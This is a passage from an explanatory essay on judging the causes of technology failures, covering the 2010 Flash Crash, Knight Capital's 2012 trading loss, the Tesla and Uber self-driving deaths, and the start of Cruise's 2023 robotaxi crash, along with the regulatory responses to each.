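But a share of volume is a poor guide to an order's influence. If two firms pass the same contract back and forth 50 times, they add a lot of volume without absorbing any of the selling. A better measure is how far selling by investors who wanted to reduce their holdings that day exceeded buying by investors who wanted to increase them. Kirilenko and colleagues put this gap at 33,944 contracts between 2:32 and the pause. The mutual fund company sold about 35,000 in the same period, so removing its order would have closed the gap, provided everyone else had traded as they did. CME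 Group also had a commercial interest in showing that its market had worked properly.

The order's size alone still doesn't seem to explain such a large fall. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) used about 400,000 orders for individual companies' shares to estimate how far a sale of a given size moves the price, then scaled the result up to the whole market. In their model, selling a given fraction of a day's volume moves the price more in a busier market. If volatility is the same, the effect grows with the cube root of the money traded, so 1,000 times as much trading makes the effect ten times as large.

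The model predicts that selling the 75,000 contracts would lower prices by 0.61%, or by as much as 2.91% under other assumptions about volatility and the links between markets. The conventional assumption, that selling 1% of all shares lowers prices by 1%, predicts a fall of 0.03%. Prices actually fell by 5.12%. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the speed of the sale explains much of the difference, which would support the claim that slower selling would have prevented the crash. Their suggestion is a conjecture, because their formula does not include speed.

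### High-frequency traders

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. The agencies' staff found that in the 14 seconds before the pause, these firms traded more than 27,000 E-minis while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. They were mostly passing contracts to one another, which the staff compared to a game of hot potato.

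Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They identified accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but ended it holding little, and classified the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. They then compared how the group's holdings moved with prices, second by second, on the day of the crash and the three days before. The pattern did not change significantly as prices fell, but slower intermediaries did change their behaviour.

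Whether the high-frequency traders made the crash worse depends on what they are compared with. Just before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought minutes earlier, and the price dropped further. A dealer with a duty to keep buying would not have done this, but the E-mini market had no such dealers. The high-frequency traders did nothing unusual compared with how they traded on an ordinary day. Even if they had kept buying, it might not have helped much, because as a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far less than the 34,000-contract gap.

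The study has two weaknesses as evidence about the cause. The agencies' staff had drawn on an early version of it, so its agreement with their report is not independent confirmation. It also covers only completed trades, so an order that somebody placed to frighten other traders and then cancelled would not appear in the data.

### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 the American authorities announced charges over that kind of order against Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home in Hounslow. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them. According to the CFTC's complaint (2015), his program typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at once, each one step further from the market price than the last. Other traders might see the orders, expect prices to fall, and sell, which would let Sarao profit from the drop.

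The complaint listed at least 12 days on which Sarao had allegedly distorted prices, including 6 May 2010. In announcing the charges, the CFTC alleged that he had "contributed to the market conditions" that led to the crash, a much weaker claim than that he was a but-for cause. CME Group (2015) responded that it and the regulators had already concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the agencies' report, in which they blamed an order for futures.

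Aldrich and colleagues tested the accusation with data on waiting orders, recorded to the millisecond, including those that never led to a trade. In the hour before the crash, they found an unusual excess of sell orders a few steps from the market price, where Sarao placed his. But the excess was similar on several days in late April and early May, when no crash occurred.

They also measured how prices moved on 34 trading days in the five seconds after the balance of orders changed. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale, the typical size of Sarao's layered orders, was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of 1%). The E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash, roughly 37,000 times as much. The small effect was statistically significant only when 6 May was included, which could mean that Sarao happened to be active on a day when prices fell for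 other reasons.

Aldrich and colleagues conclude that Sarao was probably not a but-for cause, and that the sell order in a nervous market is enough to explain the crash. Their regression is weaker evidence than the figure of 37,000 makes it seem, because an average over mostly calm days may reveal little about a market close to collapse. They concede that other firms' programs may have reacted to the distant sell orders, driving buyers away, and that nobody can now disprove this. Outsiders do not have the code those firms were running. The timing also weakens the accusation somewhat. By the government's own account, Sarao switched off his layering program at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, although his earlier orders could already have discouraged buyers.

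The question mattered for Sarao because, as World Finance's *Did the Hound of Hounslow cause the 2010 flash crash?* explains, American sentencing guidelines take account of the financial harm an offender could reasonably have foreseen. Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if his orders did cause the crash, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

No court had to decide whether Sarao caused the Flash Crash. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* records that he pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and neither charge required proof that he had. In a proposed civil settlement that the CFTC (2016) announced the same day, he admitted the agency's allegations. But Sarao could not know how thousands of other traders would have behaved without him, so his admission is poor evidence of what caused the crash.

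He originally faced 22 counts with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to Bloomberg News' *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020). Prosecutors had asked the judge not to send him back to jail. He had helped them build cases against other traders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

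Other researchers look for the cause in the links between markets. Normally, if a share or fund is cheaper on one exchange than on another, traders buy it on the first and sell it on the second, so buyers in one place support prices everywhere. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that this mechanism broke down. In a summary for INSEAD Knowledge, they report that the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. This explanation is compatible with the sell order having contributed, since a seller who can reach buyers in only one market will push the price down further.

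Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant, where parts interact in complicated ways and trouble spreads quickly. If that is right, many small events on 6 May could each have been a but-for cause, and guarding against any one of them would do little to prevent the next crash.

### Knight Capital

Knight's failure is much easier to trace. The firm sent customers' orders to exchanges through software running on eight servers. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to launch a new service for small investors, and Knight had written code to take part. The SEC's enforcement order of October 2013 describes what went wrong:

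1. The new code reused a flag, a marker in an order that switches on a particular function. The flag had once activated "Power Peg", a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.
2. Power Peg broke a large order into many small ones, and relied on a counter to tell it when the large order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.
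3. In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check.
4. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold enough.
5. Engineers who were trying to stop the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then activated Power Peg too.

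In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them.

People could agree about the cause because Knight had accidentally run something close to a controlled experiment. Seven servers with the new code handled the flagged orders correctly while the eighth, without it, did not, and when engineers removed the code from the seven, those servers failed in the same way. The Flash Crash allows no such comparison, because there was only one market that afternoon and nobody can rerun it without Sarao's orders.

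The loss still had several but-for causes, including the old code, the missing check and the decision to reuse the flag. The SEC focused on the lack of an automatic limit. Knight could have programmed its systems to stop sending orders once its financial exposure passed a set amount, which would have contained the loss whatever the software fault. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the market access rule, which already required brokers to have such controls.

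### Matching the rules to the causes

The SEC approved its first response five weeks after the Flash Crash and more than three months before the full report came out, so the report could hardly have guided it. The new rule required exchanges to pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes. When the report came out, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said that it "reaffirms the importance" of steps the agency had already taken, in a statement carried by ThinkAdvisor's *Schapiro, Kanjorski Comment on Flash Crash Report* (2010).

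From April 2013, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down replaced these pauses. It sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and nobody can trade outside that band. For the shares of large companies, the band usually extends 5% in each direction. If the best offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The bands move with the price, so a stock can still fall, but more slowly.

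Several other rules that people associate with the two failures had earlier origins:

| Rule | Problem it addresses | Origin | Position at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit Up-Limit Down | Sudden shortage of buyers or sellers for a stock | First pauses in June 2010, price bands from April 2013 | In force, permanent since 2019 |
| Market access rule | Brokers sending orders without automatic limits | Proposed in January 2010, in force from July 2011 | In force |
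| Regulation SCI | Failures in the computer systems of exchanges and clearing houses | Voluntary guidelines from 1989, binding rule adopted in November 2014 | In force |
| Consolidated audit trail | Slow reconstruction of trading after an incident | Proposed in May 2010, adopted in July 2012 | Operating, with reduced personal data and disputed funding |
| Regulation AT | Faulty or uncontrolled algorithms in futures markets | Proposed in November 2015 | Withdrawn in 2020 |

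The market access rule addresses Knight's failure most closely, but the SEC had proposed it before the Flash Crash and put it into force a year before Knight's loss. Knight's case shows that a rule that targets the right problem does little if a firm doesn't comply and nobody notices until after a loss.

Regulation SCI, which commentators often link to Knight, would not have applied to Knight's router. The rule requires exchanges and similar institutions to test their systems, plan for failures and report serious problems to the SEC, but it does not cover the software that an ordinary broker uses to send orders. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rule to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

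The consolidated audit trail records orders and trades in shares and options across the country, so that investigators don't have to spend months assembling data from separate exchanges. The SEC proposed it 20 days after the Flash Crash, and must have started work on it earlier. It took more than a decade to complete. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers, and a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how to pay for the system. The trail also leaves out futures, so it would not include the mutual fund company's E-mini order or Sarao's, although the CFTC has its own records of that market.

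Regulation AT would have required controls on automated futures trading, required some trading firms to register, and given the CFTC access to their source code. That access might have helped show how other firms' programs reacted to Sarao's orders, which Aldrich and colleagues could not determine. Trading firms objected that their code was their most valuable secret. In 2020 the CFTC dropped the proposal and adopted broad principles that leave most of the details to the exchanges.

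Two narrower measures were well matched to the problems they addressed. In late 2010 the SEC banned stub quotes, which had made trades at one cent possible. In July 2010 Congress expressly outlawed spoofing in futures markets, nearly five years before Sarao's arrest, so the charges against him enforced an existing ban.

### The test of 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the Dow Jones index dropped almost 1,100 points within minutes of American markets opening. The price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds, and most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds.

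Such a fund normally costs about as much as the shares it owns, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many shares had not started trading or were paused, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth. They stopped buying, and the funds' prices collapsed. A large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded about a quarter below its previous close, although the index never fell much more than 5%. The pauses then kept out buyers who might have closed the gap. Some pauses interrupted a recovery, because a price that rises too quickly also triggers one.

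The bands did help, as there was no repeat of Accenture's one-cent trades. But regulators had designed them for a single falling stock, and they worked badly when hundreds of related securities stopped trading at once. Over the next two years, exchanges changed how they set the first bands of the day and how they reopened trading after a pause. The SEC made the system permanent only in 2019, after a six-year pilot that gave regulators the chance to revise it.

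### Pausing without knowing the cause

Circuit breakers, rules that pause trading, are attractive when nobody agrees about the cause of a crash. A pause gives buyers time to arrive whether prices are falling because of a clumsy sell order, a spoofer or a failure of the links between exchanges, and a needless pause of five minutes does little harm. A ban on high-frequency trading, by contrast, would be justified only if one particular explanation were correct.

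Sudden crashes later recurred with different triggers, which strengthens this case. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and share prices plunged for a few minutes. Madhavan (2012) had written in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* that the reforms should reduce such disruptions, but warned that a different catalyst could still cause another crash.

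The best evidence that pauses work is the five-second halt of 2010, which CME Group credits with the recovery. The safeguard existed before the crash, and the E-mini stopped falling as soon as it took effect. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, noting that normal links between the futures and share markets did not return until about 2:55, almost ten minutes later. They also found growing delays in the reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund, starting at about the same time as the crash. When the delays reached 90 seconds, the system started labelling the reports as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Their preliminary explanation is that traders may have returned because they could now tell which prices were out of date. The pause may still have been necessary for the labelling to help.

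Regulators who rely on circuit breakers can leave open what would have happened without Sarao, but they still need to know what would have happened without the pause. In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The breaker closed the markets twice in its first week, and the regulator suspended it. Many observers believed that investors had rushed to sell before the breaker stopped trading. In March 2020 America's market-wide breakers, which pause all share trading after a 7% fall, took effect four times without a similar failure. Nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without the breakers, but the difference between the two cases suggests that their design matters a great deal.

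Price bands would also have done little to help Knight. Its trading moved prices by more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks, and it lost money by trading millions of times at slightly bad prices. Knight lacked a limit on its exposure, which is a circuit breaker that stops one firm and lets everyone else keep trading. Such a limit also works without a diagnosis, since it would have cut Knight off whether the fault lay in the old code, the new code or a mistyped order.

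## The first driving deaths, 2016 to 2020: Tesla in Florida and Uber in Tempe

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla drove into the side of a truck crossing the highway. He was the first American known to have died while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that controls speed and steering but requires the driver to keep watching the road. On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No pedestrian was previously known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car.

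Both cars kept detailed logs, so investigators could closely reconstruct the last seconds before each collision. They had much better evidence than was available after the Flash Crash, but people still disagreed about what to compare the cars with.

### Seven seconds in Florida

NHTSA calculated that Brown should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds before the crash, but he neither braked nor steered. The car's automatic emergency braking did not activate either. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the report that closed the agency's investigation, explains that carmakers had developed such systems to prevent rear-end collisions. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked had a system designed to brake for a vehicle crossing its path. Tesla's system was therefore normal for its time, and the agency found no defect.

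The comparison with other carmakers does not show whether Autopilot made Brown less attentive. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it anywhere. Autopilot was on for 37 of the last 41 minutes of Brown's trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". According to Insurance Journal (2018), the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, also criticised Tesla for giving Brown "far too much leeway" to divert his attention. His baseline was a car designed to keep its driver attentive, which no regulator required Tesla to build.

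### The 40% fall

NHTSA's closing report also found that the crash rate of Tesla's cars "dropped by almost 40 percent" after the company installed Autosteer. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted the finding the same day, and Tesla cited it again in March 2018 after another driver died while using Autopilot. The figure seemed to show that many more crashes would have happened without the system, in which case Brown's death would have to be weighed against the crashes it prevented.

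Tesla had given NHTSA data on mileage and airbag deployments for 43,781 cars. The agency counted 86 deployments in 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. The rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 deployments per million miles.

NHTSA published none of these counts. Quality Control Systems Corp., a data analysis firm, requested them in February 2017, but the agency refused because disclosure might harm Tesla's competitive position. The firm sued, and it obtained the counts in November 2018. It reported in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) that for most of the cars, the data did not give the exact mileage at which Tesla installed Autosteer. NHTSA had left out miles that it could not place before or after installation, but had still counted the crashes.

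Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes in 100 million miles before a software update and another 100 crashes in 100 million miles after it, so the update has made no difference to the crash rate. If half of the earlier mileage is missing but all the crashes are still in the data, the earlier rate appears to be 100 crashes in 50 million miles. That is double the true rate, so the update seems to have halved the crash rate.

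Something similar happened with the Tesla data, which the firm divided by how much was known about each car's mileage:

| Mileage data | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Airbag crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| One reading before installation and a later one after it | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
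| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading, so NHTSA assumed installation before sale | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

Eighteen of the 86 crashes before installation involved cars for which NHTSA had counted no miles before installation. The 39% fall would disappear if about 41 million miles were missing from before installation and none from after it. More than that may be missing, because about 58 million miles fall between the two readings for the 8,881 cars that have both. Some of those miles belong after installation, so nobody can calculate the true rates.

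Only the 5,714 cars in the first row have complete data, and their crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. That doesn't show that Autosteer was dangerous, because these cars are 13% of the total and may not be typical. The data also leave out cars that were wrecked before Tesla could install Autosteer, which makes the earlier crash rate look too low. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that, oddly, even among the cars with complete data, those that had driven further were less likely to have crashed, and it warned that the figures might not be reliable. Peter Bishop, of the safety consultancy Adelard, made a rough adjustment for the missing miles and concluded in *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW* (2019) that Autosteer made little or no difference.

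Even complete mileage data would not have shown whether Autopilot made the cars safer. NHTSA counted all miles driven after Autosteer was installed, whether or not the driver was using it. It also had no comparison group of similar Teslas without Autopilot, although such cars existed. The data on almost 44,000 cars were therefore no better a guide to Autopilot's safety than the story of one fatal crash.

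By May 2018, before the data came out, NHTSA was calling its analysis a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". Insurance Journal reports that the agency had wanted to check whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which would have been a reason to investigate further. A rough check can be good enough for that purpose, but the missing miles mainly inflated the earlier crash rate, which could have hidden such an increase.

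### The video from Tempe

The day after Herzberg died, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a human or a computer was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. Two days later the police released a video from the car's dashboard camera that seemed to prove Moir right. In it, the road ahead looks almost black, and Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the car hits her.

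Local people soon challenged it by filming the same road at night. Their videos were much brighter, which suggested that the darkness in Uber's footage came largely from its camera. On 22 March the police ran a test with the crashed car. One officer, dressed in dark clothes, stood at the edge of the road with a bicycle, and another drove towards her. The driver could see her from 637 feet away, which the car would have taken almost ten seconds to cover at 45 mph.

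The test probably exaggerated how visible Herzberg was, since the officer was driving at only 5 mph and knew what to look for. Even so, investigators who visited at the same time of night found that the streetlights lit her path well enough for a driver to see her, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). They also found that nothing had blocked the view from the driver's seat during the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. In June 2018 the Tempe police reversed the chief's first impression and called the crash "entirely avoidable".

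### What the software did

Uber's sensors did not share the camera's trouble with the dark. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead, and the system tracked her until the car hit her. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
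| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new, stationary object. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to measure her movement, it predicted that she would follow the lane. It therefore failed to predict that she would keep walking across the road. The software was not programmed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's own operators said they often saw people do so.

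The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard. Uber was worried about false alarms, and the delay gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision completely. Since it was too late for that, the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

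A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that firm braking starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to about 20 mph, at which most pedestrians survive. The brakes would have had to come on much more abruptly than Uber's settings allowed. The software was set to brake only if it could avoid a crash completely, so it did not brake to make an unavoidable crash less deadly.

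The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip. For about a third of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only afterwards.

### Four comparisons

The police chief was comparing the car with an ordinary human driver. Nobody tested how ordinary drivers react to a pedestrian at that spot, and some of them would have been distracted too. But the car, a Volvo XC90, had its own emergency braking, which was active in manual mode and switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Even a driver looking at a phone might therefore have done better than Uber's system, a possibility the chief ignored.

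Volvo's factory braking system would probably have saved Herzberg's life. Volvo simulated the crash with the system active, using 20 variations in her walking speed and angle. With no reaction from the driver, the car slowed enough in 17 of them for her to get out of the way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had a commercial interest in the result, and its model assumed perfect sensors. The system was also specified to protect pedestrians at up to 43 mph, slightly below the test car's speed as it approached Herzberg. But when Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, the Volvo either avoided it or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

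Uber had turned off Volvo's factory braking because its own radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had solved both problems and left the factory braking on, so a car with both systems was a realistic alternative. Uber also reported that a September 2018 version of its software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is weaker evidence about what was possible in March, because engineers had changed the software after studying the crash.

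The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. The estimate allowed for a bend in the road, which might have kept even a careful driver from noticing her as early as the radar did. It shows that Vasquez could have prevented the crash, but not that Uber could rely on operators to do so. People are very bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. Vasquez had driven this route 73 times in automated mode.

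The last comparison is with what would have happened if Uber had taken this weakness seriously. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, so it had reason to expect more violations. A second operator would probably have objected to the television show or seen Herzberg. No simulation can estimate how likely that is, which makes this the least certain of the four comparisons. It is also the most useful for preventing other crashes, because better supervision would help whatever mistake the software made next.

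### Blame in Tempe

The NTSB used the last two comparisons. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board also found that disabling the car's factory automatic braking had increased the risk, but it did not include this in the probable cause.

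Prosecutors had to consider Uber and Vasquez separately. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken the case because prosecutors in the county where the crash happened had a conflict of interest, found no basis for criminal charges against the company. She also warned that the video probably did not accurately show what had happened, and asked the police for expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. That analysis would compare what happened with what an attentive operator would have done. No trial examined whether a better-run company would have prevented the death. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so the question did not reach a civil jury.

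In August 2020 a grand jury in Maricopa County indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. It does not require proof that the risk caused a death, so the court could accept her plea without deciding whether Herzberg would have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road. Navinder Sarao's guilty plea over the Flash Crash also led to a conviction without settling whether his trading caused the crash.

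Awad and colleagues worry about this kind of outcome because blaming only the human gives companies little reason to improve. But Vasquez did bear responsibility, since she broke a rule she had been trained to follow.

### What changed after the crash

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had welcomed Uber's test cars in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company had no testing permit. Eight days after Herzberg's death, Ducey suspended Uber's right to test in Arizona. The suspension was easy to justify as an emergency measure, because the evidence of danger was serious and it burdened only one company. But it had very little effect, because Uber had already stopped testing everywhere the day after the crash, and other companies could still test in Arizona with a single unmonitored operator, just as Uber had.

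In November 2019 the NTSB recommended rules for the whole industry. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for handling crash risks and inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application. It asked the association of state motor vehicle agencies to promote the same approach in other states. It also asked NHTSA to make its voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California.

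NHTSA (2020) replied in March 2020 and kept the assessments voluntary. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. These reports help regulators learn from a crash, but the order does not require anyone to supervise an operator beforehand. Arizona passed a law on automated vehicles the same year, but the state still largely accepted companies' own written assurances about driverless cars.

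Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, responded more directly, issuing guidance in July 2018 that asked companies to explain how they would deal with tired or inattentive operators. For tests above 25 mph, it called for either a second operator or extra training. Officials told investigators that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Applying for state approval was voluntary at first, though all six companies testing in the state applied, and a law passed in 2022 made approval compulsory. California already required permits and operator training before the crash.

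The city of Tempe made the cheapest change. The median where Herzberg started to cross had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, so the city replaced the bricks with rocks and put up more signs. This may prevent similar crossings there, whether a person or a computer is driving the approaching car.

Uber changed the most. It went back to two operators, added cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away, removed the one-second delay, and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a crash. It tested at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. These changes addressed nearly every cause investigators had found, but they applied only to Uber, which sold its self-driving division at the end of 2020.

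The NTSB's proposals come closest to a rule based on risk. Investigators had established that inattention was a cause, 18 earlier phone violations showed that it recurred, and a written plan and an in-car camera are a small burden compared with a death. There was less evidence that official review of such plans would prevent crashes. The board admitted that nobody had studied whether state testing rules improved safety. It also noted criticism of California's requirement that companies report how often their systems handed control back to a human, which could encourage them to keep the automation running when it should hand over. The limited evidence is a reason to require specific safeguards, such as real-time monitoring of operators, and to check whether they work, but it hardly justifies Arizona's decision not to ask for a plan.

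Drivers of ordinary Teslas continued to have the same problem. In March 2019 another Tesla using Autopilot drove under a truck in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver was killed. The NTSB gave almost the same probable cause as for Brown's death: the truck driver failed to give way and the car driver relied too much on automation. The board had asked Tesla and five other carmakers in 2017 to improve how their cars detect whether drivers are paying attention, and by early 2020 only Tesla had not replied. In June 2020 NHTSA (2020) told the board that it was still researching driver monitoring and would consider action when it finished. In December 2023, after a second NHTSA investigation and more than seven years after Brown's death, Tesla recalled about two million American cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers.

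## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: one crash, three disputed questions

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco. An empty robotaxi then hit her too, stopped, and drove on with her trapped underneath. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that had been charging for driverless rides since June 2022.

People disagreed about whether an attentive driver in the robotaxi's place could have avoided hitting the pedestrian, whether such a driver would have stayed still afterwards, and whether regulators would have treated Cruise so harshly if it had told them at once that the robotaxi had dragged her. Most of the evidence comes from a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the report for its clients, Cruise and GM, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical annex. Quinn Emanuel interviewed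 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators.

### Seventeen seconds

At about 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light changed, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman stepped into it against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her. Most of the figures are Exponent's, but Philip Koopman read the first two speeds off Exponent's graph for *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

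| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, facing oncoming traffic | 15 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and a swerve to the right | 19.1 |
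| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | It stops on top of her | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again | Up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The police judged that driver most at fault, but also cited the woman for a traffic violation.

### The first contact

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Earlier research suggests that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from the robotaxi's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop, but the robotaxi reached her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. A driver who reacted only when she landed in the lane could not have avoided hitting her.

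But adding the two times exaggerates how much time a driver needed. The robotaxi reached her in 2.9 seconds while barely braking, and a car braking harder would have taken longer. Exponent itself calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before contact. A human driver who could brake as hard would therefore have had about 2.1 seconds to react after the Nissan hit her. A driver at the fast end of Exponent's range would have stopped just in time, but most would not have.

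A computer should not need two seconds to react. One of the robotaxi's cameras recorded the Nissan hitting the woman, but the car kept its speed and then sped up slightly. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan accurately, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for what would happen after one. Exponent wrote that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to that first collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure of 0.78 seconds. Cruise went further in its public statement, saying that its car "unavoidably struck her".

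Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, starts the comparison earlier, when the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed as she crossed, because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action needed for that person's safety. A driver who had held back until she reached the other side would have been further away and moving more slowly when the Nissan hit her.

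Koopman also objects that Exponent keeps changing its baseline. Exponent accepts that a highly capable machine may accelerate towards a pedestrian because it can predict her movements, but excuses the same machine for missing an obvious collision in the next lane. When the woman lands in front of the car, Exponent switches to comparing the car with a human who could not have reacted so fast.

Exponent's conclusion is probably right for an ordinary driver who noticed nothing wrong until the Nissan hit the pedestrian. It is much weaker for a cautious driver, and it doesn't excuse a machine whose makers promised it would react faster than a human. Exponent relied on published reaction times, a simpler method than the attentive-driver models that companies use in simulations.

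### Staying still

There was little dispute about the second question. Exponent found that an alert and attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

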